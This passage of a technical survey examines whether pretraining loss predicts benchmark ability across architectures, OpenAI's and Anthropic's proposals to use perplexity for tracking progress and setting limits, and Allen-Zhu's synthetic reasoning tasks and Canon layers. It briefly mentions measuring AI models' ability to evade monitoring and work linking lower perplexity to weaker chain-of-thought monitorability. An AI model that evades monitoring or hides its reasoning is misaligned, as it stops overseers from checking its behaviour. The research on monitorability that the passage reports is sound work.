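| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 |

For two very different architectures, the match is close on the Pile (a mixed collection that includes code and research papers) and on C4. It is looser on FineWeb-Edu, where Llama's test loss is 0.16 higher, and more than half of that gap comes from the easier part of ARC. Llama's average loss over five kinds of text was slightly lower (3.58 against 3.63), so text loss and test loss rank the two models in opposite orders. The same reversal appears in a pair of slightly smaller models trained on the same collection. Models with equal text loss therefore tend to get similar test results,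 but a difference of a few hundredths in text loss doesn't reliably predict which of two architectures will do better on these tests.

The curves also describe the probability of the correct answer, which is easier to predict than accuracy. One of the Mamba models' accuracy never rose above chance on the harder part of ARC, but its test loss there followed the curve as closely as on the other tests.

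### Why retrieval can still differ

The nine tests use short questions that a model answers mostly from stored knowledge and common sense, and none requires finding a detail in a long input. The results therefore don't conflict with Allen-Zhu's finding that linear models retrieve ordinary details less reliably than Transformers. His models also fit the pattern on the benchmarks that resemble these nine. Of the four designs compared earlier, the plain Transformer had both the highest perplexity and the lowest average on those benchmarks.

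Because average loss is a weighted sum, a gap in retrieval can fit within the scatter around a curve. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on a detail from far back in the text, and one model gives each of these tokens a probability of 90% while another gives them 5%. The second model's loss on them is 2.89 higher, which adds only 0.029 to its average. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat models as closely matched when their average losses differ by as much as 0.05.

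There may be a similar effect in their own figures. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4 had equal or nearly equal losses on new text from the collection they were trained on, but on text from the Pile, Llama's loss was lower in all four pairs, by 0.08 to 0.17. The Pile includes code and technical documents, which repeat names and symbols that a model can copy from earlier in the input, and this would favour Llama because it uses attention. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and the gap disappears when both designs train on the Pile.

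### Comparing architectures by the cost of reaching a loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a model's capabilities depend only on its loss, as long as the training text stays the same. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. If it holds, the best architecture is the one that reaches each loss with the least computation.

Lourie and colleagues applied this idea to the position of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a Transformer. The original design put them after each block (post-norm), and later designs put them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle which was better. Lourie and colleagues first checked whether loss corresponded to accuracy in the same way for both designs. They plotted accuracy against loss on the easier part of ARC and several similar tests, and found that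 all the points followed one trend.

This check supports the use of loss in the experiment but provides little evidence about architectures in general. Both designs are ordinary Transformers, the largest models had 134 million parameters, and the tests had to be easy enough for models of that size to make progress on.

The method is attractive because it needs little computation. When the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes about as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. But small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four random combinations of settings at each size, they could see no regular relation between size and loss. With 64 combinations,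 the relation was visible but predicted the loss of larger models poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A paper that compares two small models using a single set of settings for each may therefore be measuring which design happens to suit those settings.

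With thorough tuning, pre-norm had lower loss than post-norm at the sizes tested, which agrees with today's practice. Predictions for much larger models depended on whether the lowest possible loss could differ between the two designs. If it could, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm had the lower loss. Pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs shared the same limit. Ranking by loss is therefore safest near the model sizes that researchers have actually trained.

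In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on documents from one collection, sometimes repeating the documents and sometimes adding paraphrases of them. They also report that improvements in loss carried over to benchmarks across these settings. Repetition and paraphrase are mild changes to the training data, since every document still comes from the same source.

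### Where the link weakens

Replacing the training data source altogether has a much larger effect. In the study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4 had almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, 3.32 and 3.31 respectively. Their losses on the correct test answers were as follows:

| Test | Trained on the Pile | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.23 | 2.94 |
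| PIQA | 4.14 | 3.73 |
| MMLU | 4.51 | 5.04 |
| ARC, easier part | 6.07 | 6.34 |
| ARC, harder part | 5.58 | 5.69 |
| Average | 4.70 | 4.75 |

Training on C4 gives an advantage on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests for which Kim and colleagues found its vocabulary especially suitable, and training on the Pile gives an advantage on the other three. These differences don't show up in the loss, which is equal, or in the average over the tests. Lourie and colleagues accept that the correspondence doesn't hold when the data changes, and recommend their method only for experiments that keep the data fixed.

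Some architectures and training methods also break this relationship. On open-book questions and word problems, the looped Transformers of Saunshi and colleagues were more accurate than ordinary ones with equal perplexity. This is a counterexample to the view of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who think other architectures are unlikely to change their curves much because the Llama, GPT and Mamba designs behaved so similarly. They do mention the stacking method as an exception. They also found that some released models fell off the expected curve, possibly because those models used the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

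A base model's loss also does not measure how well the model will adapt to fine-tuning. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights slightly towards zero at every training step, can affect this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two strengths of weight decay and found no effect on their curves, but they tested only base models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, so a base model that started out worse could perform better after fine-tuning.

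Very long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues stopped their runs at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed amount of computation, but developers often train released models for much longer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, one after 2.3 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion. After the same instruction tuning, the checkpoint with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks. The paper also found that long training makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its weights. In the artificial-grammar experiments of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, training past the point where the loss levelled off improved what the model could learn next. Whether longer training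 helps seems to depend on the setup, so when choosing a model to fine-tune, it is safer to compare the candidates after fine-tuning.

Even where equal loss means equal ability, a falling loss doesn't make every test score predictable. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On some tasks accuracy stays flat and then jumps, and on others it falls as models grow, or falls and later recovers. Two models with the same loss can still get the same score on such a task, but a model with a slightly lower loss may score no better, or even worse.

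### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, extended the debate about loss from small research models to the most capable commercial ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and as one basis for common safety limits. Pachocki argues that the many techniques behind current systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text. A predictor is also a compressor, because text that it assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to encode. On this view, progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI as a whole.

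OpenAI also published its base models' losses, which it calls log-perplexities, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these are perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

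That expectation comes from extrapolating a trend, since a loss value does not show which abilities a model has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how quickly loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe a fit with two straight lines, in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

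A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not imply a sevenfold acceleration in ability, because equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that OpenAI describes its held-out sample as small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. The figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without improving them equally elsewhere. The comparison would then fail the fixed-data condition, and the published losses alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop comes from the extra code.

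Loss helps show which stage of training produced an improvement. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase infers from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Benchmark scores for the finished models could not have separated gains in pretraining from gains made afterward.

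### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much this matters. The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

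| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o3 has the highest capability score. The mismatch is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

These rankings mislead only if loss is taken to measure the finished model's ability. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, and a base model's loss cannot reflect what that training adds. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no such training, and both measures rank them in the same order. Loss also seems to track latent reasoning better than written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Hillclimbing perplexity is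 bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) both link lower base-model perplexity to better performance without written steps.

The second drawback is that developers could manipulate the loss. According to Kaplan, changes to the training method could make it look worse without making the model weaker. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the group Aether, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives probability zero to every token that contains a Z.

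Third, Kaplan expects that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. That shift would also make loss a worse measure of ability, because base loss doesn't reflect what a model gains in later training. The relation between loss and ability in past models might therefore not hold under such a limit.

Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He notes that readers can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

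### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly finished models improve when the loss of their base models stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one he took its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and fitted the formula

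$$\text{score} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

Here L is the base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer, and t is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient c, the improvement per year at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

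Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores, even though the models had trained on different text. Some of this close fit comes from the wide range of model sizes, since a model with a trillion parameters will usually beat one with 8 billion by any measure. The 6.9 points include the effects of reinforcement learning and everything else that changed with time, such as better training data or more practice on benchmark-like questions. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

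His data are also relevant to the objection about code. He measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly changed the result. Individual datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason to use several.

### Conditions for trusting a loss comparison

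Loss ranks two base models most reliably when they share training text and a tokenizer, and when researchers have tuned each design's settings equally carefully. The difference in loss must exceed the variation between random seeds, and a few hundredths is too small a difference to rank models with different architectures. Researchers should also measure loss on more than one kind of text that neither model has trained on, since models that tie on one collection can differ on another.

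A lead in loss that meets these conditions is good evidence of better average performance on short questions about knowledge and everyday reasoning. Retrieval from long inputs and multi-step reasoning still need separate tests, especially when one of the architectures being compared is linear, sparse or looped.

When models are trained on different text, a large difference in loss is still informative, as it was for the models of very different sizes that Zhang and colleagues compared. If two models have similar size and loss, the choice of training text can easily determine which one does better on a given test. For finished products from different companies, the base model's loss describes only the model before later training.

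## How synthetic pretraining tasks are built

A computer program can generate tests of retrieval and multi-step reasoning at any chosen difficulty. Some researchers give these tests to models that are already trained, which lets them control the questions but not what the models learned beforehand. Others control both by training small models from scratch on generated data.

### Generated puzzles for finished models

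*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as one number grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The model lists its moves, and a simulator checks each one.

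"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no extended reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning were at least as accurate as the reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models were more accurate, and on the largest ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. A single average over all sizes would have hidden this pattern.

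Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse on the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution fits within the 64,000-token output limit only up to about 12 disks. In a replication, one model's output broke off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded, though there were few trials. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, yet the test included larger groups and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure.

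Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses at around seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and with eight disks the first mistake typically comes around move 40. On the river crossing, most models fail with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

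Lawsen's experiment still matters for interpreting the collapse, because a model may have learned the method and still make mistakes when carrying it out move by move. A small, constant error rate can cause a steep fall in accuracy as the number of moves grows. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%.

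The number of moves is also a poor way to compare difficulty between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing, perhaps because larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, instead adjusts each puzzle until a reference model solves about 75%, 50% or 25% of the examples. This makes the difficulty tiers comparable across puzzles, but it defines difficulty by one model's performance.

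The models in these 2025 experiments are now old, but generated tests can be made harder as models improve. *Codoku* (2026) gave five frontier models newly generated programming puzzles and let them use any tools. The models solved 39% to 77% of the small puzzles and at most 54% of the large ones.

Researchers can use such tests to find out what a finished model can do, but they also have to control its training to isolate the effect of its architecture.

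### Associative recall and copying

Two older synthetic training tasks are associative recall and copying. In associative recall, the input contains a pair such as A B, and when A appears again, the model must supply B. Arora and colleagues measured the same skill in real text by separating out repeated word pairs. In copying, the model must reproduce a sequence it is given.

A Transformer can do associative recall with two attention layers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the representation of the first A contains nothing about the B that follows it. The first layer therefore copies A into the representation of B. When A appears again, the second layer attends to the position that holds the copied A and retrieves B from it.

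Allen-Zhu trained tiny Transformers to copy 500 different tokens in random order. With two layers, a width of 16 was enough for a perfect score. With one layer, the width had to be at least 128, because a single layer has to gather most of the input in one place. Both networks are far smaller than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and a width of 768.

He considers these tasks too shallow for comparing architectures. If two narrow layers can solve a task, its score cannot measure what ten more layers contribute. Recall did distinguish the architectures in his birth-year test, but those models had trained on web text. A model trained only on recall masters it much more easily, and even a single-layer Mamba2 does well on the one-look-up version of one of his own tasks.

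### Four criteria for a good task

Deep networks build complicated features out of simpler ones, layer by layer. A task that doesn't benefit from this can't show which design does it best, so Allen-Zhu requires every task to need depth.

The model must also reason without writing out its steps. Otherwise it could split a question with eight look-ups into eight questions with one look-up each, reducing the task to associative recall. Allen-Zhu argues that internal and written steps multiply, so a model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written ones completes 32 in total. He holds that only the internal steps reflect the strength of the architecture. That is debatable, since a model has to look back at its own written steps, and architectures differ in how well they do so.

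Allen-Zhu's third criterion is that tasks should fit into inputs of ordinary length, up to about 4,096 tokens, and should not require models to handle inputs longer than those in training. Performance on longer inputs varies a lot with the random seed and the order of the data, and some methods designed for them do worse at normal lengths. He adds that systems often summarise a long text before reasoning about it in detail. His tasks therefore do not test the main attraction of linear models, which is that they can process very long inputs with little computation.

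Finally, the skill should be broadly useful and not something ordinary software already does. Adding ten-digit numbers fails this test because a model can run a program instead. Llama 3 70B gets 452,352 + 547,647 wrong, but Allen-Zhu attributes such errors to a lack of practice, so they are poor evidence about the architecture.

### The five tasks

Allen-Zhu built five tasks to these criteria. Two of them, Depo and Brevo, each have a second version that uses names several tokens long.

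| Task | Skill | Settings, from easier to harder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo1 | Successive look-ups | Up to 225, 300 or 375 items, with up to 8 hops | Correct answers |
| Depo2 | Successive look-ups | Up to 75, 100 or 125 items, with up to 16 hops | Correct answers |
| Brevo1 | Branching dependencies | Up to 70, 90 or 110 items | Fully correct lists |
| Brevo2 | Branching dependencies | Up to 30, 40 or 50 items | Fully correct lists |
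| Capo | Storing facts | 50,000 to 2 million people | Bits per parameter |
| Mano | Calculating with stored facts | Up to 10, 13 or 16 operations | Correct results |
| Lano | Nested structure | Three grammars | Valid sentences |

### Depo

Depo measures how many look-ups in a row a model can do internally. The generator arranges a set of items in a cycle, so that each item has exactly one successor, and then lists the links in random order. For the cycle 1→4→2→5→3→1, the input might be the following (the commas are only for readability):

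5 3, 1 4, 3 1, 2 5, 4 2

Up to ten questions follow, each with a starting item and a number of hops. For three hops from 1, the model must follow the links from 1 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 5, and immediately answer 5. If the links were in their original order, the model could just count three pairs along.

A random guess in a cycle of 225 items is right only 0.4% of the time, compared with 33% in the 2-hop-L test described earlier. Models that score near zero can still differ in ability, so Allen-Zhu tests the largest cycles both with the maximum number of hops and with half as many. A model that fails at 16 hops may have mastered 8. For weaker designs, he also trains on versions with at most four hops.

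A model can need fewer layers than the task has hops, because each layer can work on every item in parallel. One layer could find each item's second successor, and the next could combine those results to find the fourth. In the example, the second successor of 1 is 2, and one more hop gives 5. Allen-Zhu's preliminary look inside trained models suggests that they process the cycle in a similar way before the first question appears.

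In Depo2, each name consists of five to seven tokens from a tiny vocabulary, so the model has to piece a name together before it can match it. One link takes up 10 to 14 tokens, but a Canon layer mixes only four neighbouring tokens, so it cannot span a link.

### Brevo

Brevo measures whether a model can follow several branches at once. Answering "Who are Alice's nephews?" requires this, because the model must find all of Alice's siblings and then the sons of each one. Many school mathematics problems also require it, because one quantity depends on several others.

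Each pair in the input means that the second item depends on the first. Take these five pairs:

a c, b c, c e, b d, g d

The model then receives the name of one item and must list all of that item's direct and indirect dependencies, placing each one after its own dependencies. For e, the correct answers are "a b c" and "b a c". The list "c a b" is wrong because c must come after a and b, and any list that contains d or g is wrong because e depends on neither.

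The first item of the answer is probably the hardest. It must have no dependencies of its own, and e must depend on it, directly or indirectly. Item g meets only the first condition. The model has to identify an item that meets both before it writes anything. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work on mathematics problems that found that models determine the whole order internally before writing the first item.

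The generator lets each item have at most four links in each direction, because more links would make the graph too shallow. It picks the item for the question from the last quarter of the items it added to the graph, which tends to give long chains of dependencies. It then shuffles the items and gives them random names.

Scoring is all or nothing, so a program accepts any valid order but gives no credit for a list with a missing, repeated or extra item. This exaggerates small differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that got each item right 98% of the time would produce a perfect list of 20 items in 67% of cases, while a model at 95% would do so in only 36%. Allen-Zhu sees it as an advantage of synthetic tasks that models can score 90% and 5% on them when ordinary benchmarks might show a difference of 2 points. The scoring rule can account for part of that contrast,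 so the size of a gap on Brevo is less informative than which model scores higher.

### Capo

Capo measures how many facts a model can store in its weights, using a method that Allen-Zhu developed with Yuanzhi Li in 2024. The generator invents people, gives each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and working city, and writes short biographies from these facts. Each time a person comes up in training, the generator picks new sentence templates and a new order for the sentences. With 50 templates for each attribute and a changing order, there are more than 11 trillion ways to write one biography, so a model cannot succeed by memorising the wording.

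The score comes from the model's predicted probabilities. There are 200 possible birth years, so a model that has no information about a person needs log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits to specify the year. If a trained model gives the right year a probability of 0.5, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has stored 6.64 bits. If it gives the right year a probability of 1/200, it has stored nothing. A model therefore gets partial credit for giving the right answer a high probability, or for learning the year but not the day.

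The same calculation works for the whole biography. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and two pronouns. The working city adds nothing, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. All the attributes of one person together contain

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

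*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the task for a different architecture, gives the same figure. If ℓ is the model's average loss on one person's attributes, added up over all their tokens, the stored bits per parameter are

$$\frac{N\,(47.6 - \ell/\ln 2)}{P}$$

Here N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits. Suppose a model gives one person's full set of correct attributes a probability of 1 in 1,024. That leaves 10 bits of uncertainty, so the model has stored 37.6 bits about that person. If this is its average over 100,000 people and it has 4 million parameters, it stores 0.94 bits per parameter.

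The full measure also includes the names. The generator can produce 160 million different names, so learning which 100,000 of them exist can add about 10.6 bits per person at most.

A model that has learned every fact in a small dataset might be able to store more, so training it on one dataset is not enough to measure its capacity. Allen-Zhu therefore trains models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on datasets of six sizes, and looks for the most that a model of each size can store.

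Allen-Zhu includes each person only 100 times in training. He had found earlier that after 1,000 repetitions, nearly all Transformer variants, even those without feed-forward layers, store about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 repetitions the figure is closer to 1 bit, and some variants store 1.3 times as much as others.

Capo's data is much cleaner than real text, where some facts appear very often and others almost never. In one of the earlier experiments, seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless material, and the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu leaves such material out of Capo because its effects may depend on details unrelated to the architecture.

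### Mano

Mano combines stored facts with reasoning. A question such as "Was this person born in an even month?" requires a model to recall the month and then check whether it is even. In Mano, the stored facts are the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables for the numbers 0 to 22, modulo 23, with 1,587 entries in total. The input never contains the tables, so the model has to learn them during training.

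Each problem puts an operation before the two things it applies to, which makes brackets unnecessary. For example, the model might receive

+ × 7 5 − 3 20

This means (7 × 5) + (3 − 20). The product is 35, and subtracting 23 gives 12. The difference is −17, and adding 23 gives 6. The answer is 12 + 6 = 18, and the model has to produce it without writing down the 12 or the 6.

The generator chooses the number of operations in each training problem at random, from one to the maximum. With a maximum of ten, a tenth of the training problems have a single operation, and each of these gives one table entry. The test uses only problems with the maximum number of operations. The answer is always a single token, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

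Allen-Zhu uses arithmetic that wraps around at 23 because its tables are a small, exactly known set of facts. The skill is hardly useful, and a calculator could do it, which seems to conflict with the criterion about real-world relevance. The task also relies on the assumption that a design that combines table entries well will combine facts about people well, which results on Mano cannot confirm.

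### Lano

Lano measures whether a model can learn nested structure, like clauses within sentences. Its training sentences come from an artificial grammar. The generator starts with one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, chosen at random from a few permitted sequences. It keeps replacing symbols this way until only the tokens 1, 2 and 3 remain. The model is given only the finished sentences, not the rules.

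The task is difficult because different rules can produce the same token. In a much smaller grammar, every sentence might be a part A followed by a part B, where A is either "1" or "1 2", and B is either "1" or "2 1". In the sentence "1 2 2 1", the first 2 must belong to A. In "1 2 1", the 2 could belong to either part. The real grammars have several levels of such rules and produce sentences of hundreds of tokens, so a model has to use the whole sequence to work out its structure.

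The standard method for analysing such a sentence is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and combines them into longer ones. The computation required grows with the cube of the length, so a sentence twice as long takes eight times as much. The easiest grammar, cfg3f, produces sentences of 100 to 500 tokens. The hardest, cfg3k, has one more level of rules and produces sentences about twice as long. A third grammar, cfg3j, has the extra level but fewer rules, and is between the two in difficulty.

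Allen-Zhu tests a model by giving it only the marker that starts a sentence and sampling the rest from the model's probabilities. A program then checks whether the whole sentence is valid, and a single error makes it invalid. Always choosing the most probable token would not work, because the model would produce the same sentence every time and score either 0% or 100%.

A model could do well on this test by producing only a narrow range of safe sentences, so Allen-Zhu also compares the model's probability for each next token with the true probability under the grammar. The two measures lead to the same conclusions about architectures.

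### How the training runs work

For every task except Capo, Allen-Zhu trains each architecture at four sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768. The largest matches GPT-2 small, and he adjusts the other architectures to have about the same number of parameters as the Transformers. Every architecture trains on the same examples in the same order, for the same number of steps. On most tasks he tries four learning rates and reports the best result, because a single rate might suit one architecture better than the others. Results on Mano vary more between runs, so he also uses two random seeds there.

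One Depo1 run with up to 300 items takes 100,000 steps and processes about 26 billion tokens. According to Allen-Zhu, a run on these tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than pretraining at realistic scale. To save time on Depo and Brevo, Allen-Zhu computes the loss only on the answers, since the links are random and a model gains nothing by learning to predict them.

Each design is trained at four sizes and three levels of data difficulty, which gives 12 results per task. The plain Transformer's results on an easier version of Depo1, published in Allen-Zhu's shorter version of the study, show why one result would not be enough. The table gives its accuracy on four-hop questions.

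| Maximum number of items | 8 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 512 | 8 layers, width 768 | 12 layers, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 43% | 73% | 34% | 93% |
| 300 | 100% | 85% | 52% | 67% |
| 375 | 57% | 89% | 39% | 33% |

The smallest model gets a perfect score with 300 items but only 43% with 225, and at 300 items it beats the largest model by 33 points. Most of this is probably chance, though longer training on the harder data may explain a little, since the 300-item runs take 14% more steps than the 225-item runs. Someone who tested only one size at one difficulty could reach very different conclusions depending on which they chose.

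Comparing whole tables is much safer. On the same task, gated linear attention scored no more than 19% in any of its 12 cells, below the Transformer's lowest score of 33%. Small differences between two tables are still hard to interpret, because most cells are based on four runs that differ only in learning rate.

### Easy and intermediate examples

The tests use the hardest problems, but the training data also contains easy and intermediate ones. In Depo, one-hop questions are as common as eight-hop questions, and small cycles are more common than large ones. A model can then learn one hop first and build on it to learn two, then three.

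Learning becomes erratic when the training data lacks problems of intermediate difficulty. If a model trains on one-hop and three-hop questions but no two-hop ones, it may still learn to answer the three-hop questions, but only after very long training and at an unpredictable moment. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking. An architecture could then win a comparison just because it happened to grok before training ended. Allen-Zhu suspects that ordinary web text causes this problem because it contains few reasoning examples of intermediate or high difficulty.

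He also kept the same mixture throughout training, rather than starting with easy problems and adding harder ones, because changing the mixture could make the results noisier and would add settings to choose.

This makes the training data close to ideal for learning the skill. Allen-Zhu does this deliberately because he expects real training data to improve and wants to know which architectures would benefit most. The tasks therefore measure how well an architecture learns from good examples, which may differ from how well it learns from today's web text.

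### What a failure means

Even with ideal data, a low score does not prove that an architecture cannot learn a skill. Every architecture is trained for the same limited number of steps, so Allen-Zhu interprets differences in score as differences in learning speed. In the Capo task, for example, architectures that differ clearly after 100 repetitions of each fact become almost equal after 1,000.

Learning speed still matters in practice, because real training runs are limited and a model that learns reasoning slowly may spend most of its training memorising. A score of zero does not show how much more training a design would need, but results on easier settings give some indication. A design that fails with 375 items but succeeds with 225 is probably closer to learning the harder task than one that fails at both.

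## What synthetic tasks have found about architectures

Synthetic tasks give each architecture a separate score for each skill. Allen-Zhu first compared a Transformer with GLA, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet on his five tasks. Only some of these models had a particular small component, and the ranking changed considerably when he added it to all of them.

### The first comparison

For three of the designs, the table shows the average score on each task over 12 results, one for each combination of four model sizes and three difficulty levels. The Transformer follows the widely used Llama design. The Depo rows show accuracy on four-hop questions after training on questions with up to four hops.

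| Task | Transformer | GLA | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo1 (successive look-ups) | 64% | 4% | 15% |
| Depo2 (the same, with longer names) | 98% | 3% | 34% |
| Brevo1 (branching dependencies) | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Brevo2 (the same, with longer names) | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Mano (calculating with stored facts) | 33% | 43% | 88% |
| Lano (nested structure) | 83% | 26% | 64% |

The Transformer has the highest average across the six rows, 67% to Mamba2's 41%, but that average hides Mamba2's large lead on Mano. Mamba2 leads on Mano at every model size and difficulty level tested, since its lowest score (72%) is above the Transformer's highest (66%).

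Single results are much less reliable. On the easiest Brevo2 setting, a 12-layer Mamba2 scored 95.6% at width 512 but 3.4% at width 768.

Mamba2 also did well on Capo, which measures stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu added Gated DeltaNet in a later version of the study. Gated DeltaNet did better than Mamba2 on reasoning and beat the Transformer on Brevo, but the Transformer still did better on Depo and Lano.

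### The short convolution

Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet both contain a short convolution, which mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens just before it. The Transformer and the original GLA do not. Mamba2's lead over GLA could therefore come from its widely discussed state-space equations or from this minor component.

When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its scores fell to about GLA's level, so on these tasks the convolution contributes more than the state-space equations do. Removing the convolution from Gated DeltaNet greatly lowered its scores on Mano and Lano but hardly affected those on Depo and Brevo.

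A fair comparison of architectures requires the same kind of local mixing in every model. Allen-Zhu uses Canon layers to provide this mixing. They are named after the musical canon, in which several voices play the same melody one after another.

### How a Canon layer works

A Canon layer adds a weighted sum of the current token's representation and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

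Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is a residual connection, which passes hₜ on unchanged, so the layer only has to learn what to add.

Associative recall shows why this is useful. A Transformer normally uses two attention layers to supply B when A reappears after the pair A B. The first layer only copies A into the representation of the B that follows it, which is a wasteful use of attention because attention can search the whole input. In a Canon layer, the w₁ term does this copying. The representation of B then contains information about both tokens, so a single attention layer can search for A's information and retrieve B.

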